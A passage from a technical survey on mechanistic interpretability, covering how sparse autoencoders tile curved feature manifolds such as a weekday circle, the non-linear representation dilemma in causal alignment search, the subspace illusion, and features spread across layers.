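Suppose the days of the week lie on a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0). An SAE's strengths can't be negative, so the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) alone cover only a quarter of the circle. They cover all of it if the decoder's constant vector, b_d, is (−1, −1), since the point (x, y) then has the non-negative strengths x + 1 and y + 1. When Engels and colleagues trained an SAE with only two directions on points from a circle, it shifted b_d in this way.

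Three directions 120 degrees apart need no shift, because every point lies between two of them. If neighbouring directions are φ apart and a point lies θ beyond the first, the two strengths are

sin(φ − θ) / sin φ and sin θ / sin φ

and the others are zero. The same formula works for four directions 90 degrees apart and for seven, one per weekday. The table shows the total strength averaged around the circle, which the sparsity penalty pushes down. It also shows how far each day moves when we delete the direction (1, 0), which all four dictionaries contain.

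| Directions | Average total strength | Monday | Tuesday, Sunday | Wednesday, Saturday | Thursday, Friday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two, with a shift | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.62 | 0.78 | 0.10 |
| Three | 1.65 | 1.00 | 1.07 | 0.34 | 0 |
| Four | 1.27 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0 | 0 |
| Seven | 1.07 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With two directions, the deletion moves all seven days, and Monday ends up at (−1, 0), between Thursday and Friday. With four, it moves only Monday and its neighbours. Tuesday ends up closest to Wednesday, and Sunday closest to Saturday. With seven, only Monday moves, to the centre of the circle.

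All four dictionaries reproduce the circle exactly, so their reconstruction error is the same, but the sparsity penalty is lower with more directions. The two-direction dictionary would also need both directions active on nearly every token. Most text doesn't mention a weekday, so the activation's component in the plane should usually be (0, 0), and with the shifted starting point, producing (0, 0) takes a strength of 1 on both directions. With three or more directions, all of them can stay off.

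A real encoder can only approximate these strengths, but training still tends toward the same result. When Engels and colleagues trained an autoencoder with ten directions, the directions spread out around the circle and only some were active at each point. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) found that the loss on a circle kept falling slightly as they added directions, until there were dozens.

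### Capture, tiling and dilution

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, treat an activation as a sum of points, one from the manifold of each concept present in the input. They use this as a working model and don't claim that real networks follow it exactly. The model resembles the extended linear hypothesis of Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley.

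An SAE captures a manifold if one small, fixed group of directions can reproduce every point on it. The group can have at most as many directions as the flat subspace containing the manifold has dimensions, so the limit for a circle is two. In tiling, each direction instead responds to one region of the manifold. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two forms of tiling. In shattering, the regions barely overlap, as with the seven weekday directions. In dilution, several redundant directions fire at each point, and no small group reproduces the whole manifold.

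They also prove a theorem about when capture occurs. Suppose a manifold lies in a k-dimensional subspace spanned by k of the dictionary's directions. If the absolute dot product of every pair of directions in the dictionary is below 1/(2k − 1), and the SAE reconstructs the manifold with a small error, then those k directions alone reproduce the manifold with an error of the same order.

These conditions are demanding. For a circle, the limit on the dot product is 1/3, so all directions must be at least 70.5 degrees apart, counting opposite directions as the same. A plane has room for only two such directions. The theorem therefore covers only dictionaries with no spare directions in the circle's plane, while the sparsity penalty favors adding more. The theorem also assumes an ideal procedure for choosing the strengths, rather than the SAE's trained encoder.

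To see what training produces, Bhalla and colleagues built artificial 128-dimensional activations from 48 known manifolds, six versions each of eight shapes such as circles, spheres, helices and straight segments. Each activation was the sum of points from four manifolds, with very little noise. They trained SAEs with 512 directions that keep only the largest strengths and set the rest to zero, and varied the number kept from 3 to 25. For each manifold, they picked about as many directions as the manifold has dimensions and measured how much of its contribution to the activations those directions reproduced.

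The score was highest when the SAE kept about four strengths. When it kept fewer, different manifolds shared directions, and when it kept many more, it spread each manifold over redundant directions. Even at the best score, the SAE can't have captured the manifolds completely. The eight shapes need 2.6 dimensions on average, so an activation made from four of them needs about ten active directions, and the SAE kept only about four.

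Bhalla and colleagues then trained SAEs of five designs on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B and analysed those that explained more than 85% of the variance. They tested them on prompts about concepts such as temperature, age, colour, weekdays and years. On average across concepts and SAEs, reconstruction of a manifold stopped improving only after they had included many more SAE directions than the manifold has dimensions, which suggests dilution. An individual SAE may still capture some of the concepts' manifolds. On the weekday manifold, features responded to particular days. For years, some features tracked the last digit and others the decade.

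### What a test of one feature measures

The indirect effect of one SAE feature is therefore the effect of only one part of the concept. In the seven-direction example, deleting Monday's feature affects only prompts about Monday. If all seven days are equally common in the prompts, its average effect is about a seventh that of deleting the whole plane. A researcher could easily conclude, wrongly, that the weekday has little influence on the model's answers.

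Dilution makes this worse. Suppose two nearly identical features each supply half of Monday's strength. Deleting either one leaves the activation at (0.5, 0), which still points at Monday, so a model that reads the day from the angle will give the same answer. Each feature then has an indirect effect near zero, even though deleting both removes the information about the day.

To turn Thursday into Monday, an experimenter has to switch Thursday's features off and Monday's on. Increasing only Monday's features moves the activation off the circle, as straight-line steering does. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this is why steering with single SAE features is often weak or brittle. This explanation is plausible, but their steering experiments moved between average activations and didn't use SAE features.

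Tiling may also explain why two SAEs trained on the same activations often learn different features. On an evenly filled circle, a set of seven directions works equally well at any rotation. Bhalla and colleagues found that the directions of different SAEs matched poorly, but their responses to the points of a given manifold matched well. The effect of a single feature may therefore have no counterpart in another SAE, even if both contain the same circle. Engels and colleagues had earlier asked whether individual SAE features are suitable mediators. The whole group of directions that covers the curve is a better candidate for a curved feature, provided one can find it.

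### Grouping the directions of an existing SAE

Engels and colleagues found the weekday circle by grouping similar SAE directions. For each group, they rebuilt the activations from that group's directions alone and looked at the shape they formed. The method needs a trained SAE and a similarity threshold, but no labels. On artificial data with two circles in separate planes, it recovered both circles.

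For Mistral 7B, they linked each of 65,536 directions to its two nearest neighbours and dropped links with a cosine similarity below 0.5, which left about 2,700 groups. They inspected roughly 2,000 by eye and found circles for the weekdays and the months, but no other clear case. In GPT-2, they found the three circles by inspecting about 500 of the 1,000 groups.

The worked example shows how this search can miss a circle. With seven directions, neighbours have a cosine of 0.62 and stay linked. With four, the cosine is 0 and the directions no longer form a group, as is also the case with two. The method therefore depends on the SAE having enough directions around the circle. Lowering the threshold doesn't fix this, because too low a value joins everything into one group.

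Bhalla and colleagues group features by when they are active. They record each feature a as s_a = 1 if it is on and −1 if it is off, and fit an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

p(s) ∝ exp( Σ J_ab s_a s_b + Σ h_a s_a )

The number h_a accounts for how often feature a is on. J_ab measures the direct link between two features once all the others are taken into account, and is zero if there is none. Links are positive between features that capture a manifold, because they are on together, and negative between features that shatter it, because they exclude one another. The method searches for groups of features with strong links, whether positive or negative.

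The method needs a trained SAE but no labels. In Llama-3.1-8B, it recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias. It also found a group that Bhalla and colleagues hadn't looked for, concerning measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. They also compared five measures of similarity on nine features, three each for colours, days and temperature. The Ising links and a simpler measure of joint activity separated the three concepts most clearly, and cosine similarity failed to separate them, but nine features is a very small test.

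The method works least well in dilution, where positive and negative links mix, and they found most real SAEs in this state. They call grouping after training a workaround. It is also hard to establish statistically that two rare features exclude each other. If each is on for one token in a thousand, they will coincide by chance about once in a million tokens, so the test requires many millions of tokens.

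### Starting from known values

With labelled examples, a researcher can look for the curve directly in the activations and skip the SAE. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, extends the linear probe to do this. An ordinary probe predicts a fixed target, such as the year. Modell's method also learns which functions f of the year the activations x predict best, by minimising the average of

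(f(z) − w·x − b)²

where z is the year and f has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. It then finds further functions, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. On an evenly filled circle, the first two would be a sine and a cosine of the angle. A second regression finds the direction u_k that goes with each function f_k, and the estimated curve is

φ(z) = u₁f₁(z) + … + u_d f_d(z)

Modell applied this to Llama 2 7B, using 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020 and 17,381 places in the United States. The learned functions roughly separated the decades and many of the states. Adding 100 × φ(z) to the activation at the end of a title made the model more likely to give a release year within two years of z. The effect was largest around layers 8 and 14 and disappeared by layer 20.

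The researcher has to name the concept, label it and choose a family of smooth functions in advance. For a large model, the probe may need tens of thousands of examples. It also relies on the concept being independent of everything else in the activation, which is doubtful for release years because musical styles and subjects change with the decade. The intervention adds a new year without removing the old one, so it is less clean than a swap.

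*Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) points out a further gap: steering along a fitted curve shows that a model uses it, but doesn't compare it with other shapes. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, make that comparison the main aim. The researcher proposes a shape by stating how far apart any two values should be. For dates on a circle, with the year running from 0 to 1 and two dates δ apart, the distance is

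d = 2 sin(π min(δ, 1 − δ))

The method then learns a linear projection W that makes the distances between projected activations match, by minimising

Σ ( ‖W(x_i − x_j)‖² − d_ij² )²

and scores the fit on new examples. In several models with two to three billion parameters, dates fitted a circle best and durations fitted a line with logarithmic spacing. The best shape also depended on the question. At the end of a prompt asking who took a bus first, the dates formed a circle, and when the prompt asked who was born in spring they formed clusters.

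The method can only rank the shapes it is given, and their scores are often so close that Tiblias and colleagues needed repeated resampling to choose the best one. They also warn that the logarithmic line may be a product of their data, in which the durations were logarithmically spaced. To test causality, they added noise to the fitted subspace at the date's token in Llama-3.2-3B. Accuracy fell even when the subspace had only two dimensions, while noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. This is good evidence that the model uses the subspace, but it doesn't confirm the shape, because noise in a plane disturbs a circle and a set of clusters alike.

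### Building groups into the dictionary

Another option is to make the dictionary's basic unit a small subspace. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) does this with block-sparse featurizers, which divide the dictionary into blocks of a few directions each. One version keeps the k blocks whose strengths form the longest vectors and sets the rest to zero. The sparsity penalty or limit applies to the number of active blocks, so a point can move freely within a block without raising that number. The strengths can also be negative, so two directions cover a whole circle without a shift.

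This approach needs no labels, only a block size chosen in advance. On artificial data made by summing manifolds, the best block for each manifold reproduced 93–97% of its variance, compared with about 53% for an ordinary SAE. When Fel and colleagues applied the method to InceptionV1, an image classifier, they found that neurons known for detecting curves at different angles read from one continuous manifold. In the vision model DINOv3, they found manifolds for lighting and shadows. The concepts typically had two to four dimensions.

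*A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea and Ananthram, 2026) tested the method on a harder artificial set of 64 line segments and 64 curved manifolds. The table shows the average R² for recovering them.

| Method | Concepts occur independently | Concepts tend to occur together |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, single directions | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| SAE, directions grouped after training | 0.60–0.65 | 0.41–0.59 |
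| Block-sparse featurizer | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Grouping features after training relies on which ones fire together, so it can wrongly group features of related concepts. The blocks avoid this problem, but they still split some manifolds, nearly always in two. The halves tend to cover different dimensions of the manifold rather than different stretches of it, and Jerpelea and Ananthram don't fully understand why. A rule that makes overlapping blocks compete raised the share of well-recovered manifolds from 77% to 90%. Their attempts to mix blocks of different sizes all failed.

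Each block defines a subspace that an experimenter can delete or swap. But in real image models, Jerpelea and Ananthram found that most features were split among several blocks, and they had to delete many blocks at once to see an effect. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) uses labelled objects in images during training to try to reduce this splitting, which gives up some of the advantage of an unsupervised method. The evidence for grouped dictionaries comes mostly from artificial data and vision, so it is still unclear how well they would recover features such as weekdays or years in a language model.

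### When tiles are good enough

For many uses, tiling does no harm. A company can flag text mentioning Monday with a Monday feature, or text mentioning any day of the week by combining the seven day features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that SAE features, despite their known faults, support useful detection and intervention in particular settings. Bhalla and colleagues don't reject SAEs over the mismatch between directions and curves, since accurate reconstruction preserves the geometry even when it is hard to see.

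For weekdays, tiles may even be the better description, since Gupta and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B responds to an early weekday activation in seven steps. Seven features, one per day, describe that behaviour well, though they leave out the order of the days, which a detector doesn't need.

There may still be a cost to the rest of the dictionary. Michaud and colleagues point out that directions spent on tiling a common manifold are unavailable for rarer features. In their model, the i-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and n directions reduce a feature's loss to n^−β. If β is below α, an SAE with N directions discovers a number of features proportional to

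N^((1+β)/(1+α))

which is a shrinking share of N. In one simulation, where only the most common feature was a manifold, an SAE with 100 million directions discovered just 3 million features.

We don't know whether this happens in practice. When Michaud and colleagues let the points on their artificial manifolds vary in distance from the centre, the SAEs stopped tiling and the loss levelled off early. GPT-2's weekday feature varies in this way, which is encouraging. But Bhalla and colleagues found extensive tiling in Llama, so the early levelling-off doesn't seem to prevent tiling for every real feature.

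Features that each cover one part of a curve are least adequate for explaining a computation. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the features for separate ranges of the character count were a useful clue, but a list of them doesn't show how attention heads compare the count with the line width.

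## If any encoding is allowed, does a causal test still show anything?

A network can pass a causal test for an algorithm it doesn't use if the researcher can choose any invertible map between its activations and the algorithm's variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved this in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, then trained such maps on networks that had learned nothing. This is a problem for every non-linear mediator, because a researcher who doesn't restrict mediators to flat subspaces needs some other limit on what counts as an encoding.

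### From rotations to curved maps

Distributed alignment search (DAS) is a practical test for causal abstraction. The hypothesised algorithm is a small causal model, a set of variables each computed from earlier ones. This model abstracts a network if every intervention on its variables has a counterpart inside the network and both interventions always lead to the same output. In practice, researchers test a weaker version using only interchange interventions, which replace values with those from runs on other inputs.

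The alignment map φ specifies where the variables are. It turns an activation vector into another list of the same length, and the researcher assigns some coordinates of that list to each variable. With h_o and h_c again standing for the activations on the original and counterfactual inputs, a swap gives

h = φ⁻¹( (1 − D) φ(h_o) + D φ(h_c) )

where D is 1 for the coordinates assigned to the variable and 0 for the rest. If φ is a rotation, this is the DAS formula. But φ can be any invertible map, including the curved (x, y) → (x, y − x²).

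Sutter and colleagues used reversible networks (RevNets) for their curved maps. These networks consist of many steps much like that one. Each step adds a learned function of one half of the vector to the other half, and subtracting the same function undoes the step exactly. More and wider steps make the map more flexible.

### The theorem, with four inputs

Sutter and colleagues prove that whenever an algorithm and a network meet five conditions, some alignment map gives perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA).

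Suppose a network computes "p and q", where p and q are each 0 or 1. Its hidden layer copies the inputs, so h = (p, q), and the network answers "true" if h1 + h2 is above 1.5. An odd algorithm for the same task first sets v to 1 if p equals q and 0 otherwise, then answers "true" if v and p are both 1. This algorithm is always correct, but nothing in the network computes v.

We number the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) from 1 to 4. We define φ to send the hidden state of input k to the pair (k, k), and assign the first coordinate to v. Swapping v from input 1 into input 3 then gives the pair (1, 3), which identifies both inputs. Input 1 has v = 1 and input 3 has p = 1, so the algorithm's answer is "true". No input produces (1, 3) in an ordinary run, so we can have φ⁻¹ send it to a hidden state for which the network answers "true", such as (1.01, 1). The table shows the algorithm's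 answer for every swap.

| v comes from | into (0, 0) | into (0, 1) | into (1, 0) | into (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | – | false | true | true |
| (0, 1) | false | – | false | false |
| (1, 0) | false | false | – | false |
| (1, 1) | false | false | true | – |

We give each of the 12 mixed pairs its own hidden state, three with a sum above 1.5 and nine with a sum below it, and the IIA is 100%. We can "find" a different algorithm for the same task by changing only the table. The alignment map computes the algorithm, and the network contributes only its final threshold.

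A rotation can't do this here. Swapping the component along a unit vector (r1, r2) from (0, 0) and from (1, 1) into (1, 0) gives the sums 1 − r1(r1 + r2) and 1 + r2(r1 + r2), respectively. Both sums would have to be above 1.5. Adding these two requirements gives r2² − r1² > 1, which is impossible because r1² + r2² = 1.

The general proof works in the same way, layer by layer, and each of its five assumptions supplies something the example had:

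- The possible inputs are countable, which means that one could number them, as one can number all finite texts. A single coordinate can then hold the number of a whole input.
- Different inputs have different activations at every layer. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights satisfy this with probability one, if one ignores rounding.
- At every layer, some activation vector produces each possible output. This can fail in a language model whose last layer is too narrow to make every token the top prediction, but such failures seem to be rare.
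- The network is deep and wide enough to give every variable its own coordinate, in the right order, with at least one to spare in each layer. In the example, the spare coordinate stores the original input.
- The network solves the task. Otherwise it would disagree with the algorithm even without an intervention.

These are mild conditions for a large model. The map in the proof doesn't have to be continuous. Requiring it to be smooth helps only if one also limits how sharply it can bend, because a smooth map that bends enough can achieve the same result on a finite number of inputs.

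Geiger and colleagues, in their paper on computational explanation, trace this problem to the philosophers Putnam and Searle, who argued that on a loose enough definition almost any physical object implements almost any computation. Philosophers usually responded by requiring that the object's parts also have the right causal relations to one another. The theorem shows that this requirement excludes very little if one can freely choose what counts as a part.

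### Alignments in untrained networks

A map may exist but be impossible to learn from examples, so Sutter and colleagues compared three kinds of map (plain neurons, rotations and RevNets) by scoring them on swaps held out from training.

One experiment used a network with three layers of 16 neurons, trained to compare two pairs of objects, a task from the original DAS study. With rotations, IIA for the two equality judgements fell substantially in the third layer, as it had in the DAS study. From this, a researcher would conclude that these variables are easier to find early in the network. With ten-layer RevNets, IIA was nearly perfect in all three layers, so the difference between layers disappeared. On a network with random weights, the most flexible maps reached over 80% IIA.

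The maps did fail on one algorithm, which copies the whole first object into a variable and computes everything else from it. IIA stayed near 50%, about chance for a yes-or-no answer. When Sutter and colleagues cut the training set from 1,280,000 swaps to 1,000, a RevNet reached over 99% on those 1,000, so it could memorise a small lookup table but not a large one. Geiger and colleagues cite the failure as evidence that the required maps are strikingly hard to find, which is true for this algorithm but not for the equality judgements.

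Another experiment is more damaging, because the correct answer was known. The task compares three pairs of objects and has two natural solutions. Writing A, B and C for "the objects in this pair are equal", they are

(A and B) or (B and C)

B and (A or C)

Sutter and colleagues trained one network to use the first solution internally and another to use the second. With rotations, the two networks could be distinguished, because from the second layer on, IIA was nearly perfect for the solution each network had learned and about 0.75 and 0.65 for the other one. With RevNets, the differences nearly disappeared, and both networks appeared to implement both solutions.

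#### Names in a sentence

The largest test used Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints from throughout training. In a prompt such as "Anna and Ben went to the shop. Ben gave a book to", the model should continue with "Anna". The hypothesised algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second. Switching its value should make the model name the other person.

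Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned this task. Yet RevNets aligned the algorithm with untrained models of every size, from 31 million parameters up, with an IIA of 100%. The theorem doesn't cover these untrained models, since they don't solve the task, but IIA counts only runs with a swap, and in those runs the map can supply the answer itself. During training, the loss of one such map stayed flat for thousands of steps and then dropped suddenly, as one might expect if the map was learning the task itself.

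The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task around training step 3,000. Eight-layer RevNets had near-perfect IIA at every checkpoint, including the untrained one, while RevNets with one or two layers reached that level only later in training. Rotations came close to it only in the fully trained model, and their IIA roughly followed the model's own accuracy. So the simplest map that works carries information about the model, even when the best achievable IIA doesn't. Sutter and colleagues have an intuition that this favours linear representations, but say they can't justify it formally. Rotations also sometimes had a higher IIA than the model had accuracy, which suggests that they too can learn part of a task.

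### What happens with new names?

The theorem guarantees a map only for a given set of inputs. In the four-input example, a fifth input would have a hidden state that we had not assigned a code. The RevNets did work on new sentences, but the names in those sentences had also appeared in training.

In an appendix, Sutter and colleagues repeated the test on the 410-million-parameter model with no names shared between training and testing. They could no longer find an alignment for the untrained model, even with a non-linear map. For the trained model, the non-linear map still gave a perfect alignment and the rotation a reasonably good one. This is the best available reply to their own argument, because a causal test with a non-linear map did distinguish a model that can do the task from one that can't. But it is a single experiment, and it doesn't show that testing on new names would also distinguish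 two algorithms that both solve the task, like the two solutions for three pairs.

Geiger and colleagues base their response on generalisation, arguing that a good explanation should predict what the network will do in untested cases. They accept the theorem's consequence that, if any map is allowed, a network implements every suitable algorithm. They define implementation relative to a class of permitted maps, such as all rotations or all invertible functions. Even on the loosest definition, the map is still useful because it shows how to control the network's output through the algorithm's variables, but they deny that every implementation explains the network's behaviour.

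They illustrate this with a child who sees a pair of shapes and a pair of faces and can tell whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or both don't. If the child does this by judging each pair and comparing the two judgements, and can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow, the child should succeed with arrows too. If the child fails, the original explanation was wrong or too broad. For language models, they cite work by Huang and colleagues in which variables located with linear maps helped predict whether a model would correctly answer variants of a task, such as the same price comparison in another currency.

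Testing on new inputs moves the dispute from definitions to experiments, where it is easier to settle, but "new inputs" has no fixed meaning. The untrained Pythia models passed the test on unseen sentences but failed it on unseen names. A researcher has to guess in advance which kind of new input a lookup table would fail on.

### Limiting the map

Research on probes had the same problem. A more complex probe predicts a property more accurately, but it is also more likely to have memorised the labels or learned to compute the property itself. Researchers proposed measuring how well the probe can memorise arbitrary labels, plotting accuracy against complexity, or counting the bits needed to describe the probe together with its errors. None of these proposals resolved the problem. The obvious counterparts for alignment maps are to report IIA for a range of map sizes and to run the same search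 on an untrained copy of the model.

Some work from 2026 limits the map directly, though often for other reasons. The refusal study by Kim builds its map from two blocks of the form

φ(z) = z + g(z)

and restricts g so that its output never changes by more than 0.6 times the change in its input. Each block can therefore shrink a distance to no less than 0.4 times its length and stretch it to no more than 1.6 times. Two blocks allow factors from 0.16 to 2.56. Kim uses the limit to make sure that the map is invertible, and extra blocks would loosen it quickly, since ten would allow a stretch of up to 110. It restricts the encoding only if the researcher also fixes the number of blocks.

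*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses a stricter definition of a representation, based on linear maps to and from the network's activations. These maps can't lengthen any vector, so a variable that is barely present in the activations doesn't count as represented.

Measurements by Sutter and colleagues suggest why limiting how much a map can stretch distances between activations could work. In the third layer of the trained equality network, the closest activations with different equality judgements were about 0.015 apart, while the closest with the same judgement were only 0.0003 apart. A map that only reads off the judgements can ignore the smaller distance, but a map that identifies each input has to separate activations that close together. A suitable limit could allow the first map and rule out the second, though nobody knows how to choose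 that limit for a large model without already knowing the answer.

#### Keeping variables in separate blocks

In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) start with blocks of coordinates that each represent one concept, and ask which re-encodings preserve that arrangement. Suppose we replace two binary variables, x1 and x2, with y1, which is 1 if they differ and 0 otherwise, and y2 = x2. Setting x1 to 0 now requires copying y2 into y1, so an intervention that used to set a constant depends on the current state. It also takes both new coordinates to read x1.

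Two kinds of change provably preserve every possible assignment of concepts to blocks: any invertible change within a block, including nonlinear ones, and rearranging coordinates while keeping track of which block each belongs to. Any re-encoding beyond these breaks at least one possible assignment, though it may preserve a particular one. The lookup map for "p and q" is far outside this class because it writes the whole input into both coordinates. The theorem takes the original blocks as given, so researchers can't use it to check whether those blocks were the right ones.

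#### Better tests instead of simpler maps

*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) acknowledges that a test of causal consistency doesn't by itself rule out contrived maps. As partial remedies, it recommends keeping the parts assigned to different variables separate, penalising maps that assume away real causal influences, and intervening on several variables at once.

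In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) look at which inputs an alignment works for instead of averaging over all of them. They trained GPT-2 to compute "(A and B) or C", where A, B and C are each true half the time, and found a subspace that seemed to hold the answer, with an IIA of about 0.78. When they sorted the inputs by which swaps succeeded, they saw that the subspace worked well when "A and B" was false, so the answer was C.

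Arithmetic supports this reading. If the swap transfers only C, it succeeds whenever the new C is true, which is half the time. When the new C is false, it succeeds only if the two inputs agree on "A and B", which has probability 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625. The expected IIA is therefore about 0.81, close to the observed value. Sorting the failures is a good way to find out what an imperfect mediator contains, but it wouldn't expose a lookup map with perfect IIA, because there would be no failures to sort.

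### Linear maps can mislead too

Searching only flat subspaces removes most of this freedom, but a swap can still succeed for the wrong reason. Makelov and colleagues described one way this happens, now called the subspace illusion, in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2024).

Suppose a feature f is 1 or −1, and the model stores three numbers, a, b and c. Both a and c equal f, while b is always 0. The output depends on the sign of c + 3b, so c is the real mediator. Swapping a or b alone does nothing, because a has no effect on the output and b has the same value in every run. But swapping along the direction halfway between a and b, from an input with f = 1 into one with f = −1, changes the vector (a, b, c) from (−1, 0, −1) to (0, 1, −1). The score goes from −1 to 2, and the output flips as predicted. The swap works equally well in reverse, so this direction has an IIA of 100%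 even though it doesn't include c.

Wu and colleagues replied that such illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating the swaps and are not necessarily a basic flaw of the method. According to Sutter and colleagues' summary of the exchange, the verdict also depends on the definition of causality used. The reply has some merit, because the direction in the example does control the output and can be used to change the model's behaviour. But the model doesn't normally use that direction to produce the behaviour, and most interpretability researchers want to know what it normally uses.

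We can detect the illusion in this example because b becomes 1, a value it never has on a real input. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* examines how often interventions push activations outside their normal range. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius r. Taking the first coordinate from the point (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is 1.41r from the centre. Unless the natural set is a box aligned with the coordinates, some swap will leave it. The one-coordinate swap on the weekday heptagon also left the circle, ending 1.15 from the centre instead of 1.

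The study tested three common methods: adding the average difference between two groups, replacing activations with sparse autoencoder reconstructions, and DAS. With each method, the altered activations as a group were further from the natural activations than groups of natural activations were from each other.

Some departures from natural activations are harmless. If the next step multiplies the activation by a matrix W, and the unnatural part v satisfies Wv = 0, then adding v to a natural activation h doesn't change the result, because W(h + v) = Wh. A departure is harmful when it activates a pathway that the model doesn't normally use, either producing the expected answer by another route or changing behaviour that the experiment doesn't measure. The study also added a training penalty that keeps swapped activations close to natural ones. In a language model with seven billion parameters,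 this penalty reduced the departures without lowering the accuracy of the swaps.

Staying close to natural activations doesn't solve the problem of arbitrary maps. In the "p and q" example, we sent the pair (1, 3) to (1.01, 1), right beside the natural activation (1, 1), so a check on the range of activations would miss this lookup map. Testing a new input would expose it. A careful study needs both checks, because the subspace illusion works for every input and only the range check would detect it.

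### Which curved mediators survive?

The objection hardly affects a circle in a plane. If a researcher swaps the whole plane, the result is the same whether they describe it by two linear coordinates, by an angle and a radius, or by any other invertible code, because decoding an encoded point returns the same point. The IIA is therefore the same as for the swap in linear coordinates, and the curved description can't have created any of it.

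Swapping only the angle and keeping the radius, for instance to change the day without changing how strongly the text evokes it, is a non-linear intervention, but it adds very little freedom. Choosing a plane in Llama-3.1-8B's 4,096-dimensional residual stream means fixing 8,188 numbers, and the centre of the circle adds two. A map with the design Kim used would have about 2.1 million weights at that size. Even a plane has enough freedom to fit a few dozen prompts by accident, so it too needs testing on new ones.

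A researcher can also use a shape fixed in advance to predict points that weren't used to fit it. Three corners of a regular heptagon determine its plane, its centre and the other four corners. A researcher could therefore locate the circle from Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, then test whether swapping in the predicted point for Friday produces "Friday". This should work only approximately, because real weekday features bend out of the plane, but a lookup map gives no prediction for a day left out of it. A flexible curve fitted through all seven averages is also a weaker hypothesis than a circle, because it could pass through them in almost any arrangement.

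Some of the number circles have already passed tests of this kind. The circles that Feucht and colleagues fitted on plain sums also applied to months, and Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix passed a shuffled-number control like those probing researchers recommended.

A large learned map has to meet a higher standard. It should work on new entities, fail on an untrained copy of the model, keep the activations in their normal range, and clearly outperform a flat subspace. Kim's refusal feature does not clearly outperform a flat subspace.

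## What does it mean for a feature to be spread across layers, and how does that mislead interventions?

A feature that turns up at ten layers of a model may come from one layer and simply stay in the residual stream, or the model may need all ten layers to compute it. Papers describe both as features "spread across layers", but an intervention on a single layer has very different effects in the two situations. It helps to distinguish four cases:

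- The feature persists. One layer writes it, and it stays in the running sum because no later layer cancels it.
- The feature persists but its direction drifts, because later layers remove it from one direction and write it along another.
- The feature builds up gradually. One layer writes it weakly and later layers strengthen it.
- Several layers each compute part of the feature from the same earlier information, and no single layer's output contains it cleanly. This is cross-layer superposition.

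If the feature keeps the same direction across layers, a swap along that direction works at every later layer. If the direction changes, swapping along the one that distributed alignment search (DAS) learned at layer 10 may have no effect at layer 20, even though the feature is still there. If several layers build the feature, a swap at a middle layer changes only what the earlier layers have written.

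Papers use "cross-layer superposition" in different senses. *fmxcoders* (2026) uses it in the strict sense, for features that several MLPs build in parallel. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) uses it for a few sparse features that are active together at several layers and encode one concept. That would also cover drift, since a separate dictionary for each layer could list a drifting feature many times. There is little theory for the strict case. The known limits on how many features fit in superposition depend on the width of a single representation, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* identifies no published limit for features that several layers represent jointly.

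### Layers as parallel branches

It may seem odd that a model would split one computation between layers that run one after the other. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, argue that it is fairly natural. Let F₁ and F₂ be everything that two consecutive layers add to the stream h₀. Then

h₂ = h₀ + F₁(h₀) + F₂(h₀ + F₁(h₀))

Both layers read h₀ and both add to the same sum. The only difference from two parallel branches is that the later layer also receives the earlier layer's output. If that extra input hardly affects the feature in question, then

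h₂ ≈ h₀ + F₁(h₀) + F₂(h₀)

and the two layers act like the two halves of one wider layer. Features normally involve many neurons within a layer, and nothing forces all of those neurons into the same half. Lindsey and colleagues expect such splitting mainly when a model has more layers than a computation has steps.

Experiments on whole layers support the premise. *Leveraging the true depth of LLMs* (2025) ran layers 17 to 27 of a 32-layer model in parallel, which raised its perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) by 3.1 points. Shuffling layers 15 to 25 raised it by 2.9. These losses are real but far smaller than one would expect if each layer needed the finished output of the one before. *Transformer Layers as Painters* (2024) ran the middle layers of Llama 2 7B in parallel and averaged their results. Performance declined gradually on every benchmark except mathematical word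 problems, which presumably need more steps in sequence. So middle layers depend on one another only loosely. But they may not share features, since nearly independent layers could also compute separate ones.

Lindsey and colleagues also give an example of how analyzing each layer separately makes an explanation larger than necessary. Features 1 and 2 are present from layer L onwards. The MLPs of layers L+2 and L+3 combine them, for example with an AND, into feature 3, and all three remain at layer L+4. Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on each layer yields features 1 and 2 five times each and feature 3 three times, which makes 13 features where the model has three. Most of the arrows in the resulting causal diagram connect a feature to itself at the next layer. Most of this duplication occurs because features persist across layers, and only feature 3, which two MLPs form together, might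 be a case of cross-layer superposition.

#### A scattered AND

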